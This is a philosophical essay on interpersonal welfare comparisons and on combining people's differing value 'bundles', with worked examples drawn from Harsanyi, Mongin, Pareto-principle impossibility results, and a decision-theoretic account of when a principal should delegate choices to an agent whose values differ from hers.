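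Broome finds another argument in Harsanyi and in Kenneth Arrow. If you had every one of Ana's characteristics, nothing of you would be left. So being Ana in the cottage would be exactly as good for you as the cottage is for Ana, whoever you are. Broome accepts this but denies that everyone must then have the same preference. He and the adviser could differ without either being irrational or ill-informed, and he doubts that there is always a fact about which of two lives is better. *Extended preferences* (1998) concludes that interpersonal comparisons need some basis other than preferences.

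### The problem of Olga and Neil

Greaves and Lederman agree that Harsanyi's argument fails, and ask whether his idea could survive without it. If people's extended preferences differ, we have to combine them, and their paper *Aggregating extended preferences* (2017) shows that this leads to a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem. Even if there is a good way to combine them, another difficulty remains.

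In their discussion, Olga values intellectual achievement and Neil values high earnings. Suppose each has more talent for the career the other wants.

| Life | Olga's ranking | Neil's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Neil as an academic, with great talent | 1st | 3rd |
| Olga as an academic, with some talent | 2nd | 4th |
| Olga as a banker, with great talent | 3rd | 1st |
| Neil as a banker, with some talent | 4th | 2nd |

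People who think well-being consists in getting what one prefers have to say that Olga is better off as an academic and Neil as a banker, since that is what each wants for themselves. They should also accept any comparison on which everyone agrees. Both Olga and Neil would rather be Olga as a banker than Neil as a banker, and both would rather be Neil as an academic than Olga as an academic. Together these comparisons form a circle, in which Olga the academic is better off than Olga the banker, who is better off than Neil the banker, who is better off than Neil the academic, who is better off than Olga the academic.

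The problem arises because Olga disagrees with Neil about which career would be better for *Neil*. One could avoid it by requiring that rational, fully informed people prefer whatever is better. Olga would then have to defer to Neil about his life. But if rational people could still disagree about how different people's lives compare, any such disagreement would make those lives incomparable. If even one informed person regarded education as a burden, a life with more education could not count as better than someone else's life with less. Almost every interpersonal comparison would therefore fail in a sizeable country.

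A stricter requirement would be that rational people's preferences match the facts about well-being exactly, so that they all agree. Then what Robert would prefer after idealisation could depend on whether Sarah exists, just because he has to agree with her. The account would also become empty, since one life would be better than another because rational people prefer it, and people would be rational partly because they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by citing the beliefs of someone who counts as rational only if she gets her sums right.

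I think this is a convincing case against basing comparisons on extended preferences alone. The stricter requirement is particularly unattractive to anyone who thinks in terms of bundles, because it would override people's own idealisation preferences whenever those preferences led them to different conclusions.

### Being Ana with her whole bundle

Suppose the aunt nevertheless tries to compare whole bundles. Ana squares her chances of success and treats each joined group as one subject, while Ben takes plain averages and counts every being. The aunt has to rank being Ana, with all four parts of Ana's bundle, against being Ben, with all four of his.

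Including the bundles in the descriptions isn't itself circular. Greaves and Lederman consider a similar worry, that extended preferences range over lives whose descriptions already mention those preferences. They point out that standard models of belief have the same feature, since each possible world includes what people there believe. The aunt can know that Ana squares probabilities without squaring them herself. The comparison is circular only if the aunt must use a part of her own bundle to make it, and the comparison was supposed to help decide which version of that part to use.

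The aunt's utility function biases the comparison, because she ranks Ana's and Ben's lives by what she cares about, as Broome did with the academic and the adviser. Someone else may rank them differently. But the comparison isn't circular, because she can have a preference without first knowing how Ana's stakes compare with Ben's.

An evaluator can prefer one certain life to another without any rule for handling risk, so decision rules don't make level comparisons circular. They do make unit comparisons circular if those comparisons come from gambles, because she has to choose between Ana's and Ben's decision rules before she can measure utilities. Suppose she ranks being Ben in the cottage first, being Ana in her flat second and being Ben in his flat third, and gives the first a utility of 1 and the third 0. She is indifferent between being Ana for certain and an even chance of the other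 two. Being Ana has a utility of 0.5 if the evaluator takes plain averages, as Ben does, but 0.25 if she squares the chance of the better life, as Ana does. She could avoid the circularity by judging directly which of two gaps between lives is larger. As Greaves and Lederman note, mathematicians have known since the 1930s how to construct utility functions from such judgements without gambles.

The ontology is harder to avoid, because the aunt needs a list of possible lives before she can rank them. Imagine a population of 100 separate beings and ten joined groups of ten. If she counts each being, she might have been any of 200 individuals, half of them in joined groups. If she counts each group as one subject, there are only 110, and her chance of being a joined group is 1 in 11. So she can't calculate Harsanyi's equal chances until she has chosen an ontology. The problem is milder if she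 is comparing only Ana and Ben, because both ontologies include them. She then only needs to translate what each cares about into her own concepts, although some translations leave a ratio undetermined.

Idealisation preferences raise the difficulty that Marta faced. If the comparison depends on what the aunt would prefer after reflection, the aunt needs a procedure for reflecting, and Ana and Ben may recommend different ones. Correcting a mistake about a train timetable causes no problem, because everyone's procedure would include that correction. The comparison is circular only when it depends on a correction that Ana and Ben disagree about.

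### Comparing felt welfare

Hedonists, who think well-being consists in pleasant experience, can avoid most of this. Greaves and Lederman suggest that hedonists could base interpersonal comparisons on similarities between people's brains. This works even when people have very different concepts. If the woman who funds missionaries and a neighbour who thinks there are no souls both have toothache, we can compare their pain without either having to accept the other's view of the world.

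But felt welfare may be a poor measure of what is at stake according to someone's bundle. The missionaries' supporter might feel content while every mission she paid for was failing, and the donor may care enormously about option R although it will never affect her experience. Vlaovic proposes comparing the strength of people's desires instead, using a theory that defines desires in terms of how the brain learns from reward. This would also cover desires about distant strangers. The proposal depends on the theory being right, however, and people may have strong desires they would rather not have, like Harriet's wish for her co-worker to fail.

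Neither measure helps when ontologies differ on who is having the experiences. If all ten members of a joined group wince, there may be ten pains or one. Even if we could measure the intensity of pain perfectly, we would still be unsure how many readings to add up.

### If there is no fact to find

List considers whether comparisons of felt utility have true answers. A claim is *underdetermined* if all the observable evidence is compatible with both it and a rival claim. It is *indeterminate* if, in addition, there is no fact about which is correct. List argues that interpersonal comparisons are underdetermined even on very generous assumptions about the evidence, and indeterminate if we also deny that there is a further fact. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* questions that last step, because we may have no doubt that a fact exists even when we lack decisive evidence about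 it. This reply is fair, since some definite number of people sneezed in Rome on a particular day in the year 100, though nobody can now find out how many.

Even if comparisons between people were indeterminate, we could still make them. List draws a parallel with the philosopher W. V. Quine's view that incompatible ways of translating a language could fit everything its speakers do, with no fact to decide between them. People still translate by following long-standing conventions. Similarly, a cook who serves chocolate crêpes because one guest finds Marmite revolting and another only mildly prefers it relies on a comparison that the evidence doesn't establish. List describes two ways to justify such a comparison. One is to give certain states of affairs a special moral significance, and the other is to assume a fixed connection between utility and something observable. For example, the cook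 might treat having enough to eat as the same level of utility for everyone, or assume that equally intense signs of distress indicate equal losses.

Both methods have limits when ontologies differ. The first requires states that everyone can describe. Ana and Ben can agree about what it is to have enough to eat, but they may not agree about whether rescuing a joined group is one rescue or ten. The second can use tears or a racing pulse without a shared view of the world, but someone still has to decide how many subjects these signs belong to. If comparisons are indeterminate, the aunt can't assign credences to possible exchange rates and average over them, because there would be no true rate for those credences to be about. She would have to choose a convention and defend it on moral grounds.

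Comparability can also be partial. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models comparisons as an incomplete ordering, in which some pairs of people's states have a definite order and others don't. Suppose the aunt thinks one of Ben's units is worth between 0.5 and 2 of Ana's. His gain of 6 from the cottage is then worth between 3 and 12 on Ana's scale, so the aunt can't say whether it is more than Ana's 10. If he stood to gain only 1, it would be worth at most 2, and Ana would clearly gain more.

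A disagreement about ontology can widen such a range. Suppose a joined group of ten would benefit instead of Ben, and each subject would gain 1, with the same uncertainty about units. The group's gain is worth between 0.5 and 2 if it is one subject, and between 5 and 20 if it is ten. Someone who won't choose between the two ontologies has to allow anything from 0.5 to 20, and can no longer say that Ana would gain more. But the child under the mosquito net would probably still gain more than the donor lost by giving $5, even if the range were many times as wide.

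## Judging whether people share values, and combining their bundles

The aunt's task would be easier if Ana and Ben had the same values, but it isn't obvious what that means when values have four parts. It could mean that their bundles match part by part, that they make the same choices over some range of situations, or that they would end up with the same values after each corrected their own in their preferred way.

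### Three senses of sharing values

Suppose Beth has bundle B, which counts every being separately and squares the chance of success, and Carl has bundle C, which counts each joined group as one subject and uses ordinary expected value. Both prefer option S, which is certain to help 100 separate beings, to option R, which has a 1% chance of helping 20,000 beings in joined groups of ten. Someone who saw only this choice might think Beth and Carl had the same values, but if R's chance of success rose to 6%, only Carl would switch to R.

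Watching people make more choices is a better test, but the result still depends on which choices they face. If every option either succeeds or helps nobody, an observer could not tell Beth from someone who maximises the expected square root of the number of beings helped, even after watching thousands of choices.

People whose bundles match can also make different choices. Two donors with bundle A may disagree about R because they assign it different chances of success. Matching utility functions can even cause conflict. If Ana and Ben each assign 10 to "I live in the cottage" and 0 to "I don't", their functions look identical, but they want different outcomes. The aunt has to rewrite both functions in terms of who lives there to see this.

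People can also disagree now but agree after idealisation, or the reverse. If Beth reflected and dropped her risk weighting, she would end up with bundle A, so she may reach the same values as a donor who disagrees with her about R today. Twins who both start with Marta's values could diverge widely if one studied the philosophical arguments first and the other cared for patients first.

Which of these matters depends on the reason for comparing people's values. Two people who run a small charity together mainly need to agree about the choices the charity will face. A guardian who will manage someone's affairs for decades needs to know more, because situations will arise that neither has thought about.

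### A combination that neither person wants

Suppose Beth and Carl pool their money and ask a trustee to spend it according to a single bundle that combines theirs. The trustee has four ways to choose an ontology and a decision rule from those Beth and Carl hold.

| Way of counting | Decision rule | Value of R | Value of S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth's (beings) | Beth's (*p*²) | 2 | 100 | S |
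| Carl's (groups) | Carl's (*p*) | 20 | 100 | S |
| Carl's (groups) | Beth's (*p*²) | 0.2 | 100 | S |
| Beth's (beings) | Carl's (*p*) | 200 | 100 | R |

The case is invented, but the last row shows a general danger. The trustee combines Beth's way of counting with Carl's decision rule, which gives bundle A, and so funds R even though Beth and Carl both preferred S. This combination leaves out the one reason each of them had to reject R.

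Splitting the difference doesn't reliably avoid this. Suppose R's chance of success is 3%, which makes it worth 18 to Beth and 60 to Carl. The trustee could count each group as 5.5 subjects, halfway between one and ten, and weight each chance by the average of *p* and *p*². He would then value R at

2,000 × 5.5 × (0.03 + 0.0009) ÷ 2 ≈ 170

and fund it, although both of them think it is much worse than S.

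He could instead average the values that Beth and Carl place on each whole option. R then scores 39 and S scores 100. This method can't overturn an agreement, because if both people score S higher, any average of their scores is also higher for S. But the averages don't come from any single bundle of the same kind. They weight a chance *p* of helping separate beings by (*p* + *p*²) ÷ 2, and a chance of helping joined groups by (*p* + 10*p*²) ÷ 11. The trustee's attitude to risk would therefore depend on whom he was helping, which neither Beth nor Carl thinks it should.

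### The theorems of Harsanyi and Mongin

Economists have studied a similar conflict between people's utilities and their probabilities. They usually start from the Pareto principle. If everyone prefers one option to another, a social observer, who judges on the group's behalf, should prefer it too. If everyone is indifferent between the two, the observer should be indifferent as well.

Harsanyi proved in 1955 that this principle has surprisingly strong consequences. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state his aggregation theorem as follows. Suppose that everyone accepts the same probabilities, that each person and the observer maximise expected utility, and that the observer obeys the Pareto principle. Then for every option *x*, the observer's expected utility is

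W(*x*) = *a*₁U₁(*x*) + … + *a*ₙUₙ(*x*) + *b*

where each U is one person's expected utility and the weights *a* are positive. The reasoning begins with indifference. If two options give each person the same expected utility, the observer must be indifferent between them, so W can depend only on those expected utilities. A lottery between two options averages everyone's expected utilities, and it averages W in the same way, so W must be a weighted sum.

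The theorem leaves the weights open, so the aunt still needs an interpersonal comparison to choose them.

Harsanyi's result fails when people have their own probabilities. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that if Ana and Ben have different utility functions and agree about at least one pair of options, an observer who maximises expected utility can obey the Pareto principle only if the two have the same probabilities.

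To see why, suppose Ana thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and Ben thinks there is a 40% chance. By Harsanyi's reasoning, the observer must still use a weighted sum of their expected utilities. With equal weights, this is

0.6 U_Ana(rain) + 0.4 U_Ana(dry) + 0.4 U_Ben(rain) + 0.6 U_Ben(dry)

Ana's utility counts one and a half times as much as Ben's if it rains, and the reverse is true if it stays dry. But an observer with a single utility function has to give them the same relative weight in both cases. Changing the weights can't make the two ratios equal unless she ignores one person completely. If she counts both, the ratios match only if Ana and Ben have the same probabilities. If they shared a utility function but not probabilities, the observer could average their probabilities.

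Mongin and Pivato give figures that fit a bet on the weather. Ana gains 20 if it rains and loses 10 if it doesn't, while Ben gains 20 if it stays dry and loses 10 if it rains. Each thinks they have a 0.6 chance of winning, so each expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 and wants to bet. If the loss is 25 instead of 10, each still expects to gain 2, but together they are certain to lose 5. The Pareto principle then requires the observer to favour the bet, even though the sum of their utilities is lower with the bet than without it, whatever the weather.

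According to Mongin and Pivato, the conflict remains even if the observer doesn't have to accept every axiom of expected utility theory, but only statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if its outcome is better however the world turns out. She could avoid the conflict by weighing Ana and Ben differently in different weather, but then her preferences would no longer identify one set of probabilities as her beliefs. Imprecise credences don't remove the conflict either. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a further impossibility for a more general class of preferences. It also discusses people who prefer an option only if it does better on every probability function in a set. If no function belongs to everyone's set, a planner who obeys the Pareto principle has to give some people no weight.

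*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if people's utility functions are close enough, an observer can approximately combine their preferences without making anyone a dictator, even if their beliefs differ. She can use one person's utility function with an average of everyone's probabilities, and the error is small.

### Different attitudes to risk

Beth and Carl accept the same probabilities, so Mongin's theorem doesn't cover them. *Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel 2024) reports a 2020 result by Blessenohl that is closer to their case: when people can have different attitudes to risk, the conflict between the Pareto principle and statewise dominance gets worse and affects even observers who judge outcomes by total welfare.

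A choice between two plans illustrates the problem. Ana still squares her chance of doing better, while Ben takes plain averages. Both know the coin is fair.

| Plan | If heads | If tails | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana 3, Ben 10 | Ana 3, Ben 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | Ana 10, Ben 4 | Ana 0, Ben 4 | 2.5 | 4 |

Both prefer Plan 1. But if the coin lands heads, Plan 2 gives one of them 10 and the other 4, while Plan 1 gives one 10 and the other 3. If it lands tails, Plan 2 gives them 4 and 0, and Plan 1 gives them 3 and 0. An impartial observer, who doesn't mind who gets which amount, will judge Plan 2's outcome better either way.

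Unlike the bet on the weather, this agreement doesn't depend on anyone being wrong about the facts. Ben takes the risk because he minds it less, and together they give up one unit of welfare so that Ana can avoid it. People make similar arrangements when they buy insurance, which is some reason to side with the Pareto principle here.

Cibinel keeps both principles and gives up the idea that only welfare matters to how good an outcome is. In his example, one policy flips a coin to decide which of two people gets 10 and which gets 0, and another gives each of them 5. If both people enjoy risk they prefer the coin, and if both dislike it they prefer the equal split. If the observer follows their preferences in both cases, dominance requires her to rank 10 and 0 above 5 and 5 among people who enjoy risk, and below it among people who dislike risk, although the welfare levels are the same. If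 this is right, people's decision rules affect how we should rank outcomes even when no uncertainty remains. That is uncomfortable, because a person's attitude to risk seems irrelevant when there is no risk. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber 2022) shows that a related tension already arises in evaluating one person's well-being, since no criterion can be rational, respect individual preferences and also leave risk attitudes out of the assessment of riskless situations.

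Dominance is also open to doubt. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, describe two patients with an equal claim to a single kidney. Many people think holding a fair lottery is better than giving the kidney directly to one of them. But the outcome is equally good whichever patient gets it, so dominance implies that the lottery is no better. Counting "got the kidney fairly" as a different outcome can restore dominance, but Bradley and Stefánsson point out that someone must still specify exactly how to redescribe the outcomes without contradiction.

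### Agreement for opposed reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that agreement is not in itself a reason to act when people reach it for conflicting reasons. He calls this spurious unanimity. In his example, the people of a poor country all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect it to end their traditional way of life, and welcome that. The others value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. They can't all be right about what the bridge will do, so Mongin thinks an organisation that could pay for it shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build.

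Beth and Carl also agree for conflicting reasons, since Beth rejects Carl's way of counting and Carl rejects Beth's treatment of risk. Mongin's analysis assumes that everyone maximises expected utility, though he suspects that other theories of choice also allow spurious unanimity. If we extend his analysis to bundles, the trustee isn't bound to fund S. That doesn't mean he should fund R, because removing one reason for S isn't a reason against it.

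Whether the trustee may fund R seems to depend on whether Beth and Carl have made mistakes. If Beth is right about the groups and Carl is right about risk, both would want R if they knew better. But if these parts of their bundles just describe what they care about, the trustee would be spending their money on something neither wants, to serve values neither holds.

Mongin also applies his argument to cases without any uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want only the first effect and sentimentalists want only the second, but each group accepts the effect it dislikes to get the other. Mongin still denies that their agreement is a reason to build, which goes too far. A couple might buy a flat beside a railway because he wants the station and she wants the garden, although he hates gardening and she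 hates trains. They know what they are getting, and their agreement seems a good reason for the purchase.

### Ways to combine bundles without overruling everyone

One remedy is to respect agreements only where people also agree about the relevant probabilities, so that an observer no longer has to approve the bet on the weather. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proved that an observer who follows this restricted principle will use a weighted sum of people's utilities and a weighted average of their probabilities.

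Mongin and Pivato show that even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Suppose the world is in one of three states, and Ana and Ben both start with probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Ana learns that it isn't in the third state, and Ben learns that it isn't in the first. Each now gives the middle state a probability of about 0.04. They both favour an option that pays 100 in the outer states over one that pays 100 in the middle state, and they agree about the chance that each option will pay. But their combined information rules out both outer states, so the world must be in the middle state, where the other option pays. The problem disappears if Ana and Ben tell each other what they have learned, so it makes sense to respect agreements only after people have shared their evidence. Cibinel builds this condition into his version of the Pareto principle.

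A similar restriction for bundles would respect an agreement only if people shared the parts that produced it. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) offers some support for this approach when people's beliefs are represented by sets of probabilities. A modified Pareto principle still leads to an impossibility, but a version limited to cases of common taste doesn't. For Beth and Carl, however, the restriction just lets the trustee ignore their agreement, which was the original worry.

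Some economists would respect only agreements about final outcomes and leave the observer to handle the uncertainty. Beth and Carl agree that R's success would be better than S and that its failure would be worse, so the trustee would have to use his own decision rule to choose between the programmes. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse also objected that an outcome under one description is an uncertain prospect under a more detailed one, so an observer who keeps adding detail may switch back and forth between two options. This problem is worse when people have different ontologies, because they may disagree about what counts as a complete description.

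Bargaining over choices avoids the bad combination. If the fallback is to help no one, the Nash rule gives R a product of 2 × 20 = 40 and S a product of 100 × 100 = 10,000, so the trustee funds S without having to decide who is right about risk or joined groups. But he has no combined bundle to apply to new cases, so Beth and Carl must bargain again or settle many choices in advance. Bargaining would also let Ana and Ben make the bet that is certain to lose them 5 in total. Bargaining therefore suits people who differ in what they care about better than people who differ about the facts.

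The trustee could also wait and combine Beth's and Carl's values only after each has reflected. Beth might drop her risk weighting, and Carl might decide that he should count every being. Both would then hold bundle A, which neither wants now, and choose R themselves. But if Beth keeps her decision rule and Carl keeps his ontology, the trustee will face the same problem as before. Waiting helps only if people's values move closer together, and Ngo's question about whether better concepts make values converge is still open. If the trustee builds bundle A now, he acts as if he already knew how their reflection would end.

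### Whether values are close enough to delegate

Two people with different values can sometimes let one of them decide instead of combining their bundles. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, study when a principal should hand her decisions to an agent whose beliefs and utilities may differ from hers. They have AI systems in mind, but their theorem applies to any agent who maximises expected utility.

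The most demanding case is a principal willing to delegate every decision. Herrmann and colleagues prove that this is rational only if two conditions would hold after she learned exactly what the agent believes and values and took this into account. Whenever she prefers one act to another, the agent must prefer it too. Whenever the agent thinks one event is more probable than another, she must be at least as confident of the first as of the second.

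The proof assumes that the agent knows his own beliefs and utilities, and that acts can be combined, so that one can do one thing in some circumstances and another thing otherwise. Suppose that the principal, after learning the agent's beliefs and utilities, would prefer *a* to *b*, but he prefers *b*. We can then construct a decision in which choosing between *a* and *b* changes the result only if he has those beliefs and utilities. He chooses *b*, so she would have done better to choose for herself. A single such disagreement therefore makes complete delegation a mistake. The theorem also assumes that ties can go either way and that the principal can compare at least two guaranteed outcomes.

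Delegating a particular decision requires much less agreement. Suppose a donor with bundle A could let Carl choose between R and S, and Carl can find out beforehand whether R will work. If she chooses alone, she funds R and expects to help 200 beings. Carl will fund R if it is going to work, since 2,000 groups are better than 100 separate beings on his count, and S if it isn't. She can then expect

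0.01 × 20,000 + 0.99 × 100 = 299

so she should let him choose. Now replace R with a programme that has a 50% chance of helping 500 beings in joined groups. She values it at 250, but Carl will fund S even if he knows the programme will work, because he counts only 50 subjects. Delegating would reduce the expected number from 250 to 100. Carl's values are close enough to hers for one of these decisions and not for the other.

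An example from Herrmann and colleagues shows how a small difference in values can cancel the benefit of better information. A box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and leaving it shut is worth 0. A principal who always opens it gets 2 on average. Her agent learns one of the values that the box doesn't contain. If he shared her values, she would get about 2.33 on average by letting him decide. But if he were equally likely to value opening the box at 4 more or 3 less than she does, she would get only about 1.92, so she should decide herself.

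This test is more useful than asking whether two people have the same values. The principal can ask which decisions the agent will face, what he knows that she doesn't, and how often his values would lead him to choose something worse for her. The theorem doesn't cover an agent like Beth, who doesn't maximise expected utility, but the principal could still predict Beth's choices and compare them with her own.

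### Cooperating with distant agents

Caspar Oesterheld's proposal, like the Evidentialist's Wager, relies on correlations with distant agents who decide much as we do. Someone who accepts evidential decision theory can treat her decision to promote these agents' values as evidence that they will promote hers. Oesterheld concludes that she should pursue a compromise among all their values. She would then have to compare her values with those of agents she will never meet, estimate what they care about, perhaps in terms of concepts she lacks, and decide how much weight to give each of them. The proposal also relies on agents who share one part of her bundle, her way of deciding, but want different things. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that the idea can guide action, at least for humans and early AIs. He sketches a model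 of decision-making on which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. If he is right, her willingness to compromise is only weak evidence that agents with different values will do the same, and she has much less to gain from it.
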